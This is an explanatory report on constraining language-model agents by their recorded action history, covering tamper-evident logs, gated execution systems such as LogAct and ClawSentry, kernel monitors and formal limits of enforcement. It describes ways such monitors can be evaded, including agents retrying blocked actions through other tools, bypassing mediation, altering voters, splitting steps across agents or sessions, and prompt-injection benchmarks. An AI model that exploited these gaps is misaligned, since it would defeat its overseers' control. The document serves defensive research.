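# Using an agent's recorded action history to constrain its future actions

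## What it means for a record of past actions to limit later ones

A history-based constraint is a rule that bases what an agent may do next on a record of what it has already done. Most everyday restrictions on software don't depend on history. A program either has permission to send email or lacks it, regardless of what it did earlier. Computer security researchers have studied history-based constraints for decades as history-based access control. *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* (2014) traces that work back to a paper on conflicts of interest in finance, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Those early rules restricted market analysts, and within a decade researchers had applied the idea to programs downloaded from the web. It now matters for language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which files to open, which tools to call and in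 what order. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Zhou and Zhang say access control is difficult for these agents because an agent picks its own path through a task, and its permissions may change along the way.

### The parts of the scheme

An agent here is anything that chooses its own next step while pursuing a task, whether a person, a program or a robot. An action is a step with an effect outside the agent, such as opening a file or sending a message. The trace, or history, is the ordered sequence of actions the agent has taken, with their inputs and results. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) represents each step as a triple of type, input and output. It also counts a call to the language model as a step, which shows that the level of detail in a trace is a design choice. A less detailed trace leaves out decisions that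 a rule might need to check.

The record is the stored description of the trace, and a rule can use only what it contains. It may be incomplete or wrong. It may also contain entries other than the agent's actions, such as a manager's approval or a request that the system refused. A monitor is a component outside the agent that reads the record and allows, blocks or changes each action the agent proposes.

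Let A be the set of all actions the agent could attempt and h the record so far. The constraint is a function P that maps each record h to a permitted set P(h) ⊆ A. When the agent proposes an action a, the monitor checks whether a belongs to P(h). If it does, the action runs, the monitor adds an entry for it, and the next proposal is checked against P(h′), where h′ is the longer record. If it does not, the monitor blocks the action. The scheme assumes that no action with an effect bypasses the monitor, and even then there are requirements that no such monitor can enforce.

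Kaptein and his co-authors use a more general function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and some facts shared across the organisation, and returns the probability that the action breaks a policy. P(h) is the yes-or-no version of this function. They require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the same record gets the same result.

### An office agent and the limits of a fixed list

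Suppose an office agent can read public files, read a confidential file about a pending deal, email colleagues and email outsiders. Its employer wants it to be able to do all four, and none of them is objectionable alone. But if the agent emails an outsider after reading the deal file, the email may leak the terms of the deal. Kaptein and colleagues give nearly the same case, a database read followed by an external email, and point out that inspecting either step alone would not reveal the problem.

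A fixed list of permissions cannot prevent this leak without also blocking legitimate work. If the list allows both the deal file and outside email, the agent can leak the file. Removing the deal file makes the agent useless for work on the deal, and removing outside email stops it from answering clients even on days when it has opened nothing confidential. A rule based on the record can allow all four actions at the start and withdraw outside email once the deal file appears in the record.

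The fixed list rules out more safe sequences than the history-based rule does. The agent can carry out 16 different sequences of two actions, and only one of them, reading the deal file and then sending an outside email, is dangerous. A list of three actions permits 9 of these sequences, while the history-based rule permits 15. Of the 1,024 sequences of five actions, the list permits 243 and the history-based rule permits 648. The rule excludes only sequences in which the agent sends an outside email after reading the deal file. Some of those emails would have been harmless, such as a note to a caterer, but the rule blocks them anyway because the record includes the opening of the file and not the contents of the email.

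A fixed list is the special case in which P(h) is the same set for every h. Companies usually use systems of this type. Role-based access control ties permissions to a job role, and attribute-based access control ties them to properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances. According to *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), both evaluate a request at a single point in time and don't account for how earlier decisions should affect later ones.

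In 1989, Brewer and Nash made the argument against fixed permissions with a different example. A market analyst may hold inside information on at most one company in each group of competitors, but may freely choose which. An analyst who has opened Oil Company A's files can still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. To apply the rule, the computer records every access in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each file. Brewer and Nash compared this with the Bell–LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives each person a clearance and a set of need-to-know categories. With three groups of three companies, there are 27 conflict-free sets of categories. Assigning each analyst one of these sets at the outset prevents conflicts, but analysts can then no longer choose their companies. If everyone is given all the categories instead, nothing stops an analyst from opening the files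 of two competitors.

They also give a practical case in which an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over one of his companies. The safety of the handover depends on whether the colleague has already opened a competitor's files, and the fixed categories do not contain that information. The categories could change as the analyst reads, but they would then be a record of past accesses.

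History-based rules can allow a program to do more than a blanket ban would. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998) proposed them for that purpose in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*. Web browsers of the time barred untrusted programs from opening local files, which ruled out even a harmless text editor from a little-known company. They proposed instead letting a program read local files if it had never opened a network connection, and open a connection if it had never read a local file. No program, whatever its origin, could then read the disk and send out what it found. They also saw that the history has to outlast a single program, since an attacker could run several in turn that each follow the rule but together break it. The same problem arises if the office agent reads the deal file on Monday and writes to the outsider in a new session on Tuesday.

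*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) pairs 60 workplace tasks that break a company policy with 60 safe counterparts. In seven of the risky tasks, as in the office agent's case, the violation depends on what the agent has read earlier in the session. In one of these, the user has the agent read a document cleared for partners and a confidential quarterly report, then asks it to send an outside partner a combined summary. Each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, carried out between 54 and 59 of the 60 risky tasks, which cover eight kinds of violation. These results are weak evidence of disobedience, because Wu and Gong had deliberately removed every sign of which documents were restricted, so the models lacked the facts they needed. A monitor with a perfect list of file names would have failed in the same way. For a rule about the deal file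 to work, either the record or a register that the monitor can consult has to mark that file as confidential.

### A growing record and shrinking permissions

An append-only record is easy to confuse with a tightening rule. A record is append-only if anyone with access can add entries but nobody can change or remove them. Let h ≤ h′ mean that h′ is h with zero or more entries added at the end. An append-only record guarantees that the records at successive moments satisfy h₀ ≤ h₁ ≤ h₂ and so on. A rule is tightening if the permitted set P(h) never gets larger as the record gets longer, so that h ≤ h′ always implies P(h′) ⊆ P(h). The append-only guarantee does not involve P, so nothing about permissions follows from it.

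The ban on outside email after reading the deal file is a tightening rule. Once that read is recorded, no later entry lifts the ban. Suppose the office agent has a fifth action, deleting a particular file, which it may take only after a manager has approved the deletion. This is an enabling rule, because an entry in the record permits something that the rule forbade before. The same append-only record can support both rules at once.

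| Record so far | Outside email | Deleting the file |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Deal file read | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Deal file read, deletion approved | Forbidden | Permitted |

Between the top row and the bottom one the record has only grown, while the permitted set has lost one action and gained another.

In some systems, a longer record can add to an agent's permissions but never reduce them. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a framework for organisations that share sensitive data, such as hospitals. An agent justifies each action with statements from the parties concerned, such as a patient's consent, and an agreement currently in force. Statements and completed actions are never lost from the system's history. The paper proves that an action permitted now will also be permitted at any later time when its agreement is in force,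 however many statements and actions have accumulated, because the statements that justify it still exist. Permissions can shrink only if the parties withdraw an agreement, since agreements are not part of that permanent history.

In other designs, rights can both shrink and grow. In Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), every piece of code has a fixed set of rights, and a running program's current rights are the intersection of the rights of all the code that has run so far. If a trusted library calls an untrusted component that lacks the right to delete files, the library cannot delete files afterwards either. In Banerjee and Naumann's description of the mechanism, permissions after execution are at most those before it. But Abadi and Fournet also provide an explicit operation that lets a piece of code restore rights, up to its own fixed set.

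A summary of the record that can only increase may restrict or expand an agent's permissions, depending on the rule that uses it. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), each session has a sensitivity level that can rise but never fall, and a prohibition flag that cannot be cleared once set. Permissions shrink under that design because a separate rule blocks tools that send data out once the flag is set. A designer could instead use a rising counter to expand permissions, for instance by granting new powers after a hundred approved actions.

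A rule can also be a tightening rule when the record is not append-only. The email ban is one example, but if someone can erase the entry for the deal file, the agent can send outside email again even though the rule has not changed. Keeping a forbidden action forbidden therefore requires both a tightening rule and an append-only record. With an enabling rule, a manager who regrets an approval cannot remove it from an append-only record. She has to add a revocation, and the rule has to check which of the two entries came last. The permission can therefore switch on and off for as long as the record grows.

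### Why such a rule needs memory

Researchers usually describe an agent that acts step by step with a Markov decision process. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. The agent tries to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached the present state. According to Osogami (2025), in *Position*, safety researchers using this framework typically mark certain states, or certain pairs of state and action, as unsafe.

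If the office agent's state is defined as the contents of all files and mailboxes, a rule based only on state and action can't determine when the agent may send outside email. Reading a file doesn't change those contents, so the agent is in the same state whether it has just read the deal file or a public file. The rule must forbid outside email in the first case and permit it in the second.

We can fix this by adding the missing memory to the state. Let m start at 0 and change permanently to 1 when the agent reads the deal file. The pair (s, m) is then a state in the full sense, and the rule that the agent may not send outside email when m = 1 again depends only on the present. Often very little memory is enough. Edjlali and colleagues needed two yes-or-no values for their rule about files and connections. Kaptein and colleagues propose a short list for each task, including items such as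 the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has handled, whether anyone has approved, and the number of steps so far.

Such a summary supports only the rules its designer had in mind. Suppose the firm later decides that outside email is acceptable if the agent read the deal file before the deal became public. Checking that rule requires the date the agent read the file, which is in a full record but not in the single value m.

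### Why alignment researchers look at records

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, are interested in action records because the alternatives are hard. People disagree about which values an agent should be given. Limiting its effects on the world, as impact measures do, requires someone to define and observe the relevant effects. Osogami argues that nobody can do this for the gravest risks, because the state of an open-ended environment is mostly hidden and no one knows in advance which of its features would signal a coming catastrophe. Actions are easier to define and observe, because designers fix the set of possible actions when they build the agent and an observer can log each one as the agent takes it.

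Designers can also leave out any single action that is plainly harmful, so on this view the remaining danger lies in long sequences of individually harmless steps. Osogami's simplest proposal is to cap the length of these sequences. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 autonomous actions carry very low risk, regulators may allow sequences of T. A human must then step in before a new sequence can begin. In the terms used above, the cap combines tightening with enabling. The permitted set P(h) equals A while the record holds fewer than T actions since the last human intervention, and is empty once it holds T. Between interventions the set can only shrink, but each intervention added to the record restores it in full.

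The cap requires no theory of value, but it depends on the inference from T − 1 to T. That inference is harder to justify when the record contains actions without states, because the same actions can be safe in one situation and ruinous in another. Osogami replies that the starting situation may matter little in practice, by analogy with ergodic processes, in which the influence of the starting state fades over time. He grants that the real world is generally not ergodic, and he offers the cap as a baseline for further research rather than a sufficient solution.

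## Keeping the record complete and append-only

Osogami's cap and the ban on outside email both fail if an entry is deleted, altered or never written. Cryptography is very good at exposing deletions and alterations, but it does almost nothing to reveal actions that were never recorded. Catching those depends on where the monitor is placed and what it can observe from there.

### Hash chains

Most secure logs rely on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

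Suppose the office agent's record has four entries. In e₁ the agent read a public file, in e₂ it read the deal file, in e₃ it emailed a colleague, and in e₄ it read another public file. A hash chain gives each entry a value computed from that entry and the value before it. Starting from a fixed Y₀, the system computes

Y₁ = H(Y₀, e₁), Y₂ = H(Y₁, e₂), Y₃ = H(Y₂, e₃), Y₄ = H(Y₃, e₄).

If someone replaces e₂ with an entry for a harmless file, Y₂ changes, and so do Y₃ and Y₄. Anyone who noted the old Y₄ can recompute the chain from the altered record and see that the new Y₄ is different.

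But a person who can rewrite the entries can usually rewrite the chain values too, so the checker needs something the attacker can't change, such as a copy of Y₄ on another machine or a secret key. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) presents a version with keys for a machine that only occasionally communicates with a trusted one. One of its examples is an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank's computer.

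The wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key A₁. For entry j, the wallet computes Yⱼ and a tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), where MAC stands for message authentication code, a value that nobody can produce without the key. The wallet then hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over the wallet after the fourth entry finds only A₅. Because nobody can run the hash function backwards, he can't recover A₂ and forge a tag for a new e₂. The bank still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry under a key derived from Aⱼ, so the attacker can't read the earlier entries. The bank can give an outside verifier the keys to selected entries without letting the verifier alter them.

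Schneier and Kelsey set out the scheme's limits at the start of their paper. Once an attacker controls the wallet, he can make it log whatever he wants and delete old entries or the whole file. Cryptography only guarantees that the bank will notice, and only if the wallet contacts the bank again. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can't overwrite anything, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one doesn't have this problem, since it can send each entry away as soon as it creates it.

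### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof records

A record is tamper-evident if a later check will reveal any change to it, and tamper-proof if nobody can change it at all. Hash chains make a record tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. Append-only hardware appliances are meant to make it tamper-proof, but Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that the security of these appliances depends on their working correctly.

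The difference matters more for a record that controls permissions than for one that auditors read afterwards. If someone removes e₂ on Monday and the next check is on Friday, the monitor will permit outside email for four days. The check will detect the removal, but the terms of the deal may already be public. A monitor that relies on a tamper-evident record therefore has to check it before each decision or work from a copy that the agent can't reach. An office agent is normally online, so keeping the copy elsewhere is usually feasible.

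### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain from the beginning takes as many steps as there are entries, which is slow if done before every action. Crosby and Wallach proposed a tree of hashes instead. In their setting, an untrusted logger stores events for many clients, and auditors challenge it to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier contents.

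transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the tree with four records, which fits the office example. The system first hashes each entry separately, giving a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. It then hashes them in pairs, b = H(a₁, a₂) and c = H(a₃, a₄), and finally computes the root r = H(b, c). This structure is a Merkle tree. As in the chain, any change to an entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

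An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the record with a given root. To prove that e₂ is there, the logger supplies two hashes, a₁ and c. The checker hashes e₂ to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get b, combines b with c, and compares the result with r, without seeing the other three entries. The number of hashes in the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the record adds one hash. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a Merkle tree of AI agents' actions and measured an inclusion proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a record of 10,000 entries.

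A consistency proof shows that an older record is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the checker stored the root when the record held only e₁ and e₂, so that the root was H(a₁, a₂), which equals b. The logger now supplies c, and the checker tests whether H(b, c) equals the new root r. If anyone has altered e₁ or e₂ since, the test fails. If the checker had stored the root of three entries, H(b, a₃), the logger would supply b, a₃ and a₄, and the checker would use them to rebuild both the old and new roots. In the notation used earlier, a consistency proof is evidence that h ≤ h′.

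Neither proof shows that an entry is absent. The email ban depends on whether the record contains an entry for the deal file, and no number of inclusion proofs for other entries can show that it doesn't. The monitor has to read the whole record or maintain the single value m itself as entries arrive.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their name. Anyone can check that a log only grows, but a dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. People can detect this only by comparing the roots they received. Zhang's system runs on one person's computer, where there may be nobody to compare with, and Zhang concedes that the system would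 need to publish its roots outside that computer to get this protection.

### Logging before acting

If a system acts before writing the entry, a crash between the two steps leaves the action missing from the record. If it writes the entry first, the same crash leaves an entry for an action that may never have happened. For the email ban, a surplus entry is much better than a missing one, because the agent loses a permission but nothing leaks. Databases have long written the entry first, a practice known as write-ahead logging, so that they can recover after a failure.

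*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) applies a shared append-only log to language-model agents at Meta. An agent can't act until the log contains both the intended action and a decision to allow it. The Driver, which calls the language model, appends the model's proposed action as an intention. Voters read the intention and append their votes. A Decider counts the votes under the current policy and appends a commit or an abort. After a commit, the Executor carries out the action and appends the result, which the Driver passes to the model when requesting the next step. After an abort, the action doesn't run and the Driver goes back to the model.

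When nothing has failed, at most one intention is in progress at a time. This matters for rules that depend on the history. If the office agent could propose reading the deal file and emailing an outsider at the same time, a voter might approve the email before the record included the read.

A voter can be a set of fixed rules, a program that analyses code, or another language model. The Decider's policy is also an entry in the log, and only administrators can add policy entries. An auditor can therefore see what the agent did and which policy was in force at each decision.

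If the Executor crashes partway through an action, the log contains the commit written beforehand but no result, and nobody knows how much of the action took place. Running the action again might send the same email twice. The restarted Executor therefore only reports that it restarted, and the model proposes steps to find out what happened, which go to the voters like any others.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The agent ran on an unnamed model from 2024.

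| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No voters | 48.2% | 81.4% |
| Rule-based voter | 1.4% | 49.5% |
| Rule-based voter, with a language model able to overrule its refusals | 1.4% | 78.4% |

The rules alone blocked a lot of legitimate work, but adding the language model let nearly all of it through. With both in place, the task completion rate fell by 3 percentage points overall, and the average time per task rose from 6.7 to 12.2 seconds. Together they stopped every unwanted action on the environment. The attacks that still succeeded involved only a reply, so they produced no intention for the voters to judge.

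This is weaker evidence than the table suggests. To write the rules, Balakrishnan and colleagues had a language model study the target model's own runs, so the rules already fitted the attacks they would face. A newer model with no voters resisted every attack and completed 91.8% of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because its developers had trained it with AgentDojo or similar attacks in mind. The experiment also didn't compare voters that could read earlier entries with voters that could read only the current intention. It shows that this kind of gate can stop bad actions while allowing most good ones, but not how much of the benefit came from the history.

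The language-model voter also adds a risk, because it reads the results of earlier actions, which may contain text that an attacker wrote to influence a model. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not claim that such a voter will catch every unsafe action. They reserve hard guarantees for conventional checks of well-defined properties, and they recommend combining the two types.

### Whether to record refusals

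LogAct logs an abort when the Decider rejects an action. Other systems handle rejected actions differently, and this choice determines which rules the record can support.

Zhang's program, the PunkGo kernel, leaves most refused actions out of its log. Each agent has a list of targets it may write to and a budget of "energy", a unit that limits how much it can do. When an agent submits an action, the program checks it against the list, calculates the energy it needs, reserves that amount, deducts it, and adds an entry to the log. An action leaves no entry if it is outside the agent's list or needs more energy than the agent has. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted 20 actions, of which 5 were out of bounds, and the log afterwards held the other 15.

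Zhang accordingly defines a log as complete if it contains every action that passes the boundary check and has enough energy. Completeness is one of five invariants, or properties that should always hold, that he claims for his system. The others are that the log only grows, that its root always matches its contents, that out-of-bounds actions never enter it, and that no agent's energy falls below zero. He supports these claims with small tests and with proof sketches that no proof-checking software has verified. In one test, he changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and that entry's inclusion proof then failed, as it should.

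Zhang acknowledges that security logs normally keep failed attempts, because a run of failures can reveal someone probing for weaknesses, but he argues that probing limits itself by using up energy. This is hard to reconcile with his own sequence of steps, in which the boundary check comes before energy is deducted and a rejected action goes no further, so an out-of-bounds attempt appears to use no energy. The argument works better for actions that need a person's approval, because the agent loses 20% of the energy it had reserved if the person refuses. The log also keeps both the request and the answer for these actions. Zhang adds that a user could configure the program to log the other refusals.

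*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats refusals as some of the most useful entries in a record. The system supervises coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Its designers worried that a blocked agent would try for the same result in different words or with a different tool. A monitor that judges each call separately checks every one of these attempts but can't detect that it has already refused the same thing.

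ClawSentry translates each proposed action into a description of its effect, including the capability it uses and its target. If it blocks the action, it stores that description for the rest of the session and compares later proposals with it. Fixed rules handle exact repeats. Where the resemblance is uncertain, a language model judges whether the new action is a follow-up to the old one. This model can't block or allow actions. If it judges that the action is a follow-up, a second model reviews the action more carefully. The second model can read files but can't change them or run commands.

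To measure what this memory contributes, Wang and colleagues removed it and repeated a test with GPT-5.4 on 60 cases from SkillsSafety, a benchmark of add-on packages that contain malicious instructions. Excluding a few cases that failed for technical reasons, attacks succeeded in 7 of 55 cases (12.73%) with the memory and 11 of 57 (19.30%) without it. A difference of four attacks could easily be chance. The agent also completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks without the memory, 29.82% against 25.45%. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so they were not designed with ClawSentry's defences in mind.

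Another reason to record refusals, besides that experiment, is that a system that discards them can't apply any rule about repeated attempts. Keeping them takes some storage and requires every entry to state whether the action took place. Otherwise, a rule would treat a blocked read of the deal file as a real one.

### What enforcement requires

A perfectly preserved record does not restrain an agent by itself. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which an agent may take any action and choose whether to log it. An authority can later ask the agent to justify what it did, and the agent can use its log as evidence. This suits organisations that share data without a common gatekeeper, and it gives agents a reason to keep good records, but it does not stop an agent that is willing to be caught.

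Blocking an action in advance requires complete mediation, which means that every action with an effect passes through the monitor. LogAct fell slightly short of this in the AgentDojo test, where a reply to the user had an effect but was never sent to a voter. The PunkGo kernel falls much further short, because agents run commands themselves and then submit a report with the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the report's format but not whether it is true. Zhang compares this with Certificate Transparency, whose logs show that an authority claims to have issued a certificate, but not that its contents are true. His completeness invariant therefore covers only the actions that agents report, and commands that agents run themselves are recorded after they run.

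The agent must also be unable to modify the monitor. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider what happens when a voter wrongly approves an unsafe action. If the action damages something in the environment, the log still describes correctly what happened, and the voters can still judge the next action. If it changes the Executor, later results may be false, although comparing the log with the environment could reveal this. The worst case is an action that changes the voters or the Decider, because then one mistake removes the protection from all later actions. LogAct is designed to run these components on separate infrastructure that the Executor can't reach. In the published tests, the voters and the Decider ran in their own processes, but the Driver shared one with the Executor.

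Finally, the agent must not be able to write to the record except by acting. Making the log append-only doesn't prevent this, because an agent can add a false approval to the end without changing any earlier entry. LogAct addresses the problem by letting each component write only certain types of entry. The Executor, for example, can append results but not votes or commits. ClawSentry applies the same principle to exceptions. An operator can state that a session legitimately needs access to a sensitive location, but only through a channel reserved for operators, so text that the agent reads on a web page can't create an exception.

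All of these systems depend on the layer beneath them being trustworthy. Zhang assumes that nobody with administrator rights on the computer is hostile, because a hostile administrator could stop the program, edit the database and build a new tree with valid hashes. Running the program inside protected hardware would help, but he leaves that for future work.

### Where the monitor can sit

A monitor can sit at a gateway between the agent and its tools, as in ClawSentry. A small adapter for each agent program catches a tool call before it starts, sends it to the gateway and waits for a response. The gateway receives the tool's name, its arguments and the earlier calls in the session, which is close to the level at which people write rules. A rule like "no outside email after the deal file" is easy to express if the tools are called "read file" and "send email". But once a tool has started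 a program, the gateway doesn't monitor what the program does. It can examine the output afterwards and use what it finds to judge later actions more strictly, but it can't undo the call or withdraw the output from the agent.

A monitor in the operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls files, networks and running programs, sees much finer detail. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or make a connection, whichever tool started it. The usual kernel filters are fixed lists. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026), they can block all connections of a certain type or none, but can't base that decision on which file the program read earlier. Galletta's system, BPFence, makes this possible on Linux by keeping track of earlier actions. In his example, a program may read a private login key and then open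 a remote-login connection, but the kernel then blocks it from starting another program.

BPFence translates each policy into a small state machine that runs inside the kernel, and Galletta proves that the state machine matches the policy. He also distinguishes events that the kernel can stop from events that it can only observe, because some of the points where a monitor can attach in Linux come after an operation has taken effect. The compiler rejects any policy that would require blocking an event the kernel can only observe. Without that check, an administrator might believe that a rule was blocking something when it was only producing alerts.

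A kernel monitor also checks the exact values that the kernel will use, whereas a request checked by a monitor in an ordinary program may change before the kernel carries it out. But Zhang notes that kernel logs contain individual operations, such as opening or writing a file, and can't connect them to an agent's task or to the authority it was acting under. If the office agent sends email through a web service, the kernel handles only an encrypted connection, so the monitor can't determine whether the recipient is a colleague or an outsider. A kernel program of this type also can't pause for an hour while a manager decides whether to approve an action.

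LogAct's voters are separate processes that read a shared log. They can examine a whole block of code before it runs, together with the user's request and the results of earlier steps. The Executor waits for the commit, so the voters don't have to be fast. But they have to predict the code's effects by reading it, and they can't rely on the current state of the environment, because another user or program might change it between the vote and the action.

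| Position | What the monitor sees | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Tools, arguments and earlier calls in the session | A tool call before it starts | What a program does after the tool has started it |
| Operating-system kernel | Opened files, connections and started programs | Operations that it can intercept in advance | The task, the authority behind it and the contents of encrypted messages |
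| Separate process with a shared log | Proposed code, the user's request and earlier results | Any intention before it runs | Effects that are hard to predict from the code, and actions nobody submits |

These positions can complement each other. A company could enforce the email ban at the gateway and use the kernel to confirm that no program opened the deal file without a matching tool call. Zhang suggests a similar cross-check between the actions agents report and the operations the system observes. He warns that matching the two is itself a research problem, because one reported action may correspond to a long series of kernel operations.

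### What the record can still miss

Code that the agent writes for itself is the most awkward gap, because a single log entry can then cover many effects. In another of Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, the task was to compute checksums for about 2,000 folders. The first agent worked slowly and was stopped partway. A second agent processed the remaining 816 folders with a single piece of code, which the log records as one intention. The code was harmless, but Osogami's cap would have counted it as one action, and would have counted a program that deleted 816 folders the same way. A monitor in the kernel could count the files instead, but a limit on file operations is a different rule from a limit on decisions, and setting it at a safe number would require separate evidence.

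Delegation creates a similar problem. If the office agent reads the deal file and asks a second agent to write to a client, the read is in one history and the email is in another. LogAct gives each agent its own log and leaves most questions about coordination between agents to later work. The benchmarks Wang and colleagues used don't cover long tasks shared among several agents. In Galletta's example, the monitor keeps a separate state for each process, and his guarantees assume that an attacker does not deliberately spread the steps across several processes.

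Zhang's system partly addresses this. Only a human can create an agent, and an agent can delegate no more authority to another agent than it has, whether in targets, types of action or remaining budget. This keeps delegation from increasing permissions, but it doesn't give the second agent's monitor a record of what the first agent has read. The agents would need to share a record, or each delegated task would have to include a summary of the history behind it, such as the current value of m.

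When an agent's record ends with the session, the next session starts with no record of what the agent tried before, a gap that Edjlali and colleagues noticed in 1998. ClawSentry has this gap because it keeps its record of refusals for only one session. LogAct can store its log on remote machines, where it survives a crash, but a durable log only helps if the new session's monitor reads it. Someone also has to decide which sessions belong to the same history. Sessions could be grouped by agent name, user or task, and each choice would link the office agent's actions differently.

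Keeping records for longer conflicts with privacy law, which can give people a right to have their data erased. Zhang proposes encrypting entries under separate keys and destroying a key when someone is entitled to erasure, though he has not yet built this. The tree remains valid because its hashes cover the encrypted text. But once a key is destroyed, a monitor can no longer check that entry to see whether the agent read a particular file. Unless the monitor saved the relevant fact in a summary beforehand, the rule that depended on it will stop working, even though the record still passes every consistency check.

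## Which rules can be enforced by watching the past

Some requirements can't be enforced even with a complete record and a monitor that nothing bypasses. The monitor has the agent's past actions and the action it now proposes, but no information about what the agent will do later or what it would have done if the files had contained something else. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if a monitor observes only the current run and can respond to a violation only by halting that run, then every rule it can enforce is a safety property.

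A rule is a safety property if every violation can be detected at some finite point in the trace and nothing that happens later can repair it. The term comes from research on concurrent programs and has little to do with danger. "No outside email after reading the deal file" and "never open a file whose name begins with Q" are both safety properties, even though breaking the second would cause no obvious harm.

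### Three conditions

Schneider defines a policy broadly, as any test that a program's whole set of possible runs either passes or fails. A run is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. He then derives three conditions that a policy must meet for a halting monitor to be able to enforce it.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if each run can be checked on its own, because the monitor observes one run and can't apply a test that depends on what happens in others. Formally, there must be a test R on single runs such that a set S of runs satisfies the policy exactly when R(σ) holds for every σ in S.

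Violations must also be permanent, meaning that if R(τ) fails for a finite run τ, it must fail for every run that begins with τ. Suppose the office agent's employer requires it to file a copy of every outside email in the client's folder. After sending an email, the agent is in violation until it files the copy. The monitor can't rely on the agent to do so, because the agent may crash first, and the complete run would then violate the rule. But if the monitor halts the agent before it sends the email, it also prevents the runs in which the agent would have filed the copy.

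Finally, every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. If R(σ) fails, R must already fail for some finite prefix of σ, because a monitor can only decide to halt a run based on the steps up to that point.

These conditions correspond to the permitted sets from the start of the report. After a compliant record h, the monitor allows an action a exactly when R holds for h followed by a, so P(h) = {a ∈ A : R(ha)}. Conversely, for any function P, the runs that take only permitted actions form a safety property, because any other run takes a forbidden action at some point and no later action can undo that.

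Safety properties therefore include rules that expand permissions. "Delete the file only after a manager has approved" is one, because approval after the deletion does not satisfy the rule. One of Schneider's examples is an access-control system in which users grant and revoke rights while it runs.

This also means a firm can write its rules separately. Several monitors in series enforce all their rules at once, permitting only runs that every rule allows. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces every weaker one, but it blocks runs that the weaker rule would have allowed.

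Schneider's theorem shows that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not that it can enforce all of them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor able to stop any action can enforce a safety property if and only if both a computer can decide whether any given finite run complies and an agent that has done nothing complies. The second condition is needed because a policy could otherwise forbid every run, including the empty one, and halting the agent would not make it comply.

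### The email ban as a security automaton

Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata, which have a set of states and a list of the transitions that each action causes. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor checks for a transition for that action from the current state. If there is one, the action runs and the automaton moves to the next state. Otherwise the monitor stops the agent. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, which is nearly the office agent's rule.

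| Current state | Read a public file | Read the deal file | Email a colleague | Email an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 (deal file not read) | Stay at 0 | Go to 1 | Stay at 0 | Stay at 0 |
| m = 1 (deal file read) | Stay at 1 | Stay at 1 | Stay at 1 | No transition |

Halting the agent is harsher than refusing a single email. Schneider also considers a monitor that refuses a step, tells the agent, and lets it try another. He finds that giving the monitor this alternative to halting doesn't change which rules it can enforce.

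The table enforces the ban only if the column headed "email an outsider" also covers other ways to send text out of the firm, such as a calendar invitation or a comment in a shared document. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that whoever writes the rule must find them all.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, and some safety properties need them. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. To enforce it, the monitor has to store a total that can grow without limit. Schneider expected the rules people want in practice to need only modest memory.

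### Requirements about the future

The rule "every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run can still go on to satisfy it. For example, an agent that has ignored a client's request for a year could still answer it tomorrow.

Whether a finite run with an unanswered request counts as a violation or as compliant, one of Schneider's conditions fails. If it counts as a violation, the violation isn't permanent, because a later answer repairs it. If it counts as compliant, an agent that reads public files forever and never answers commits a violation that can't be detected at any finite point.

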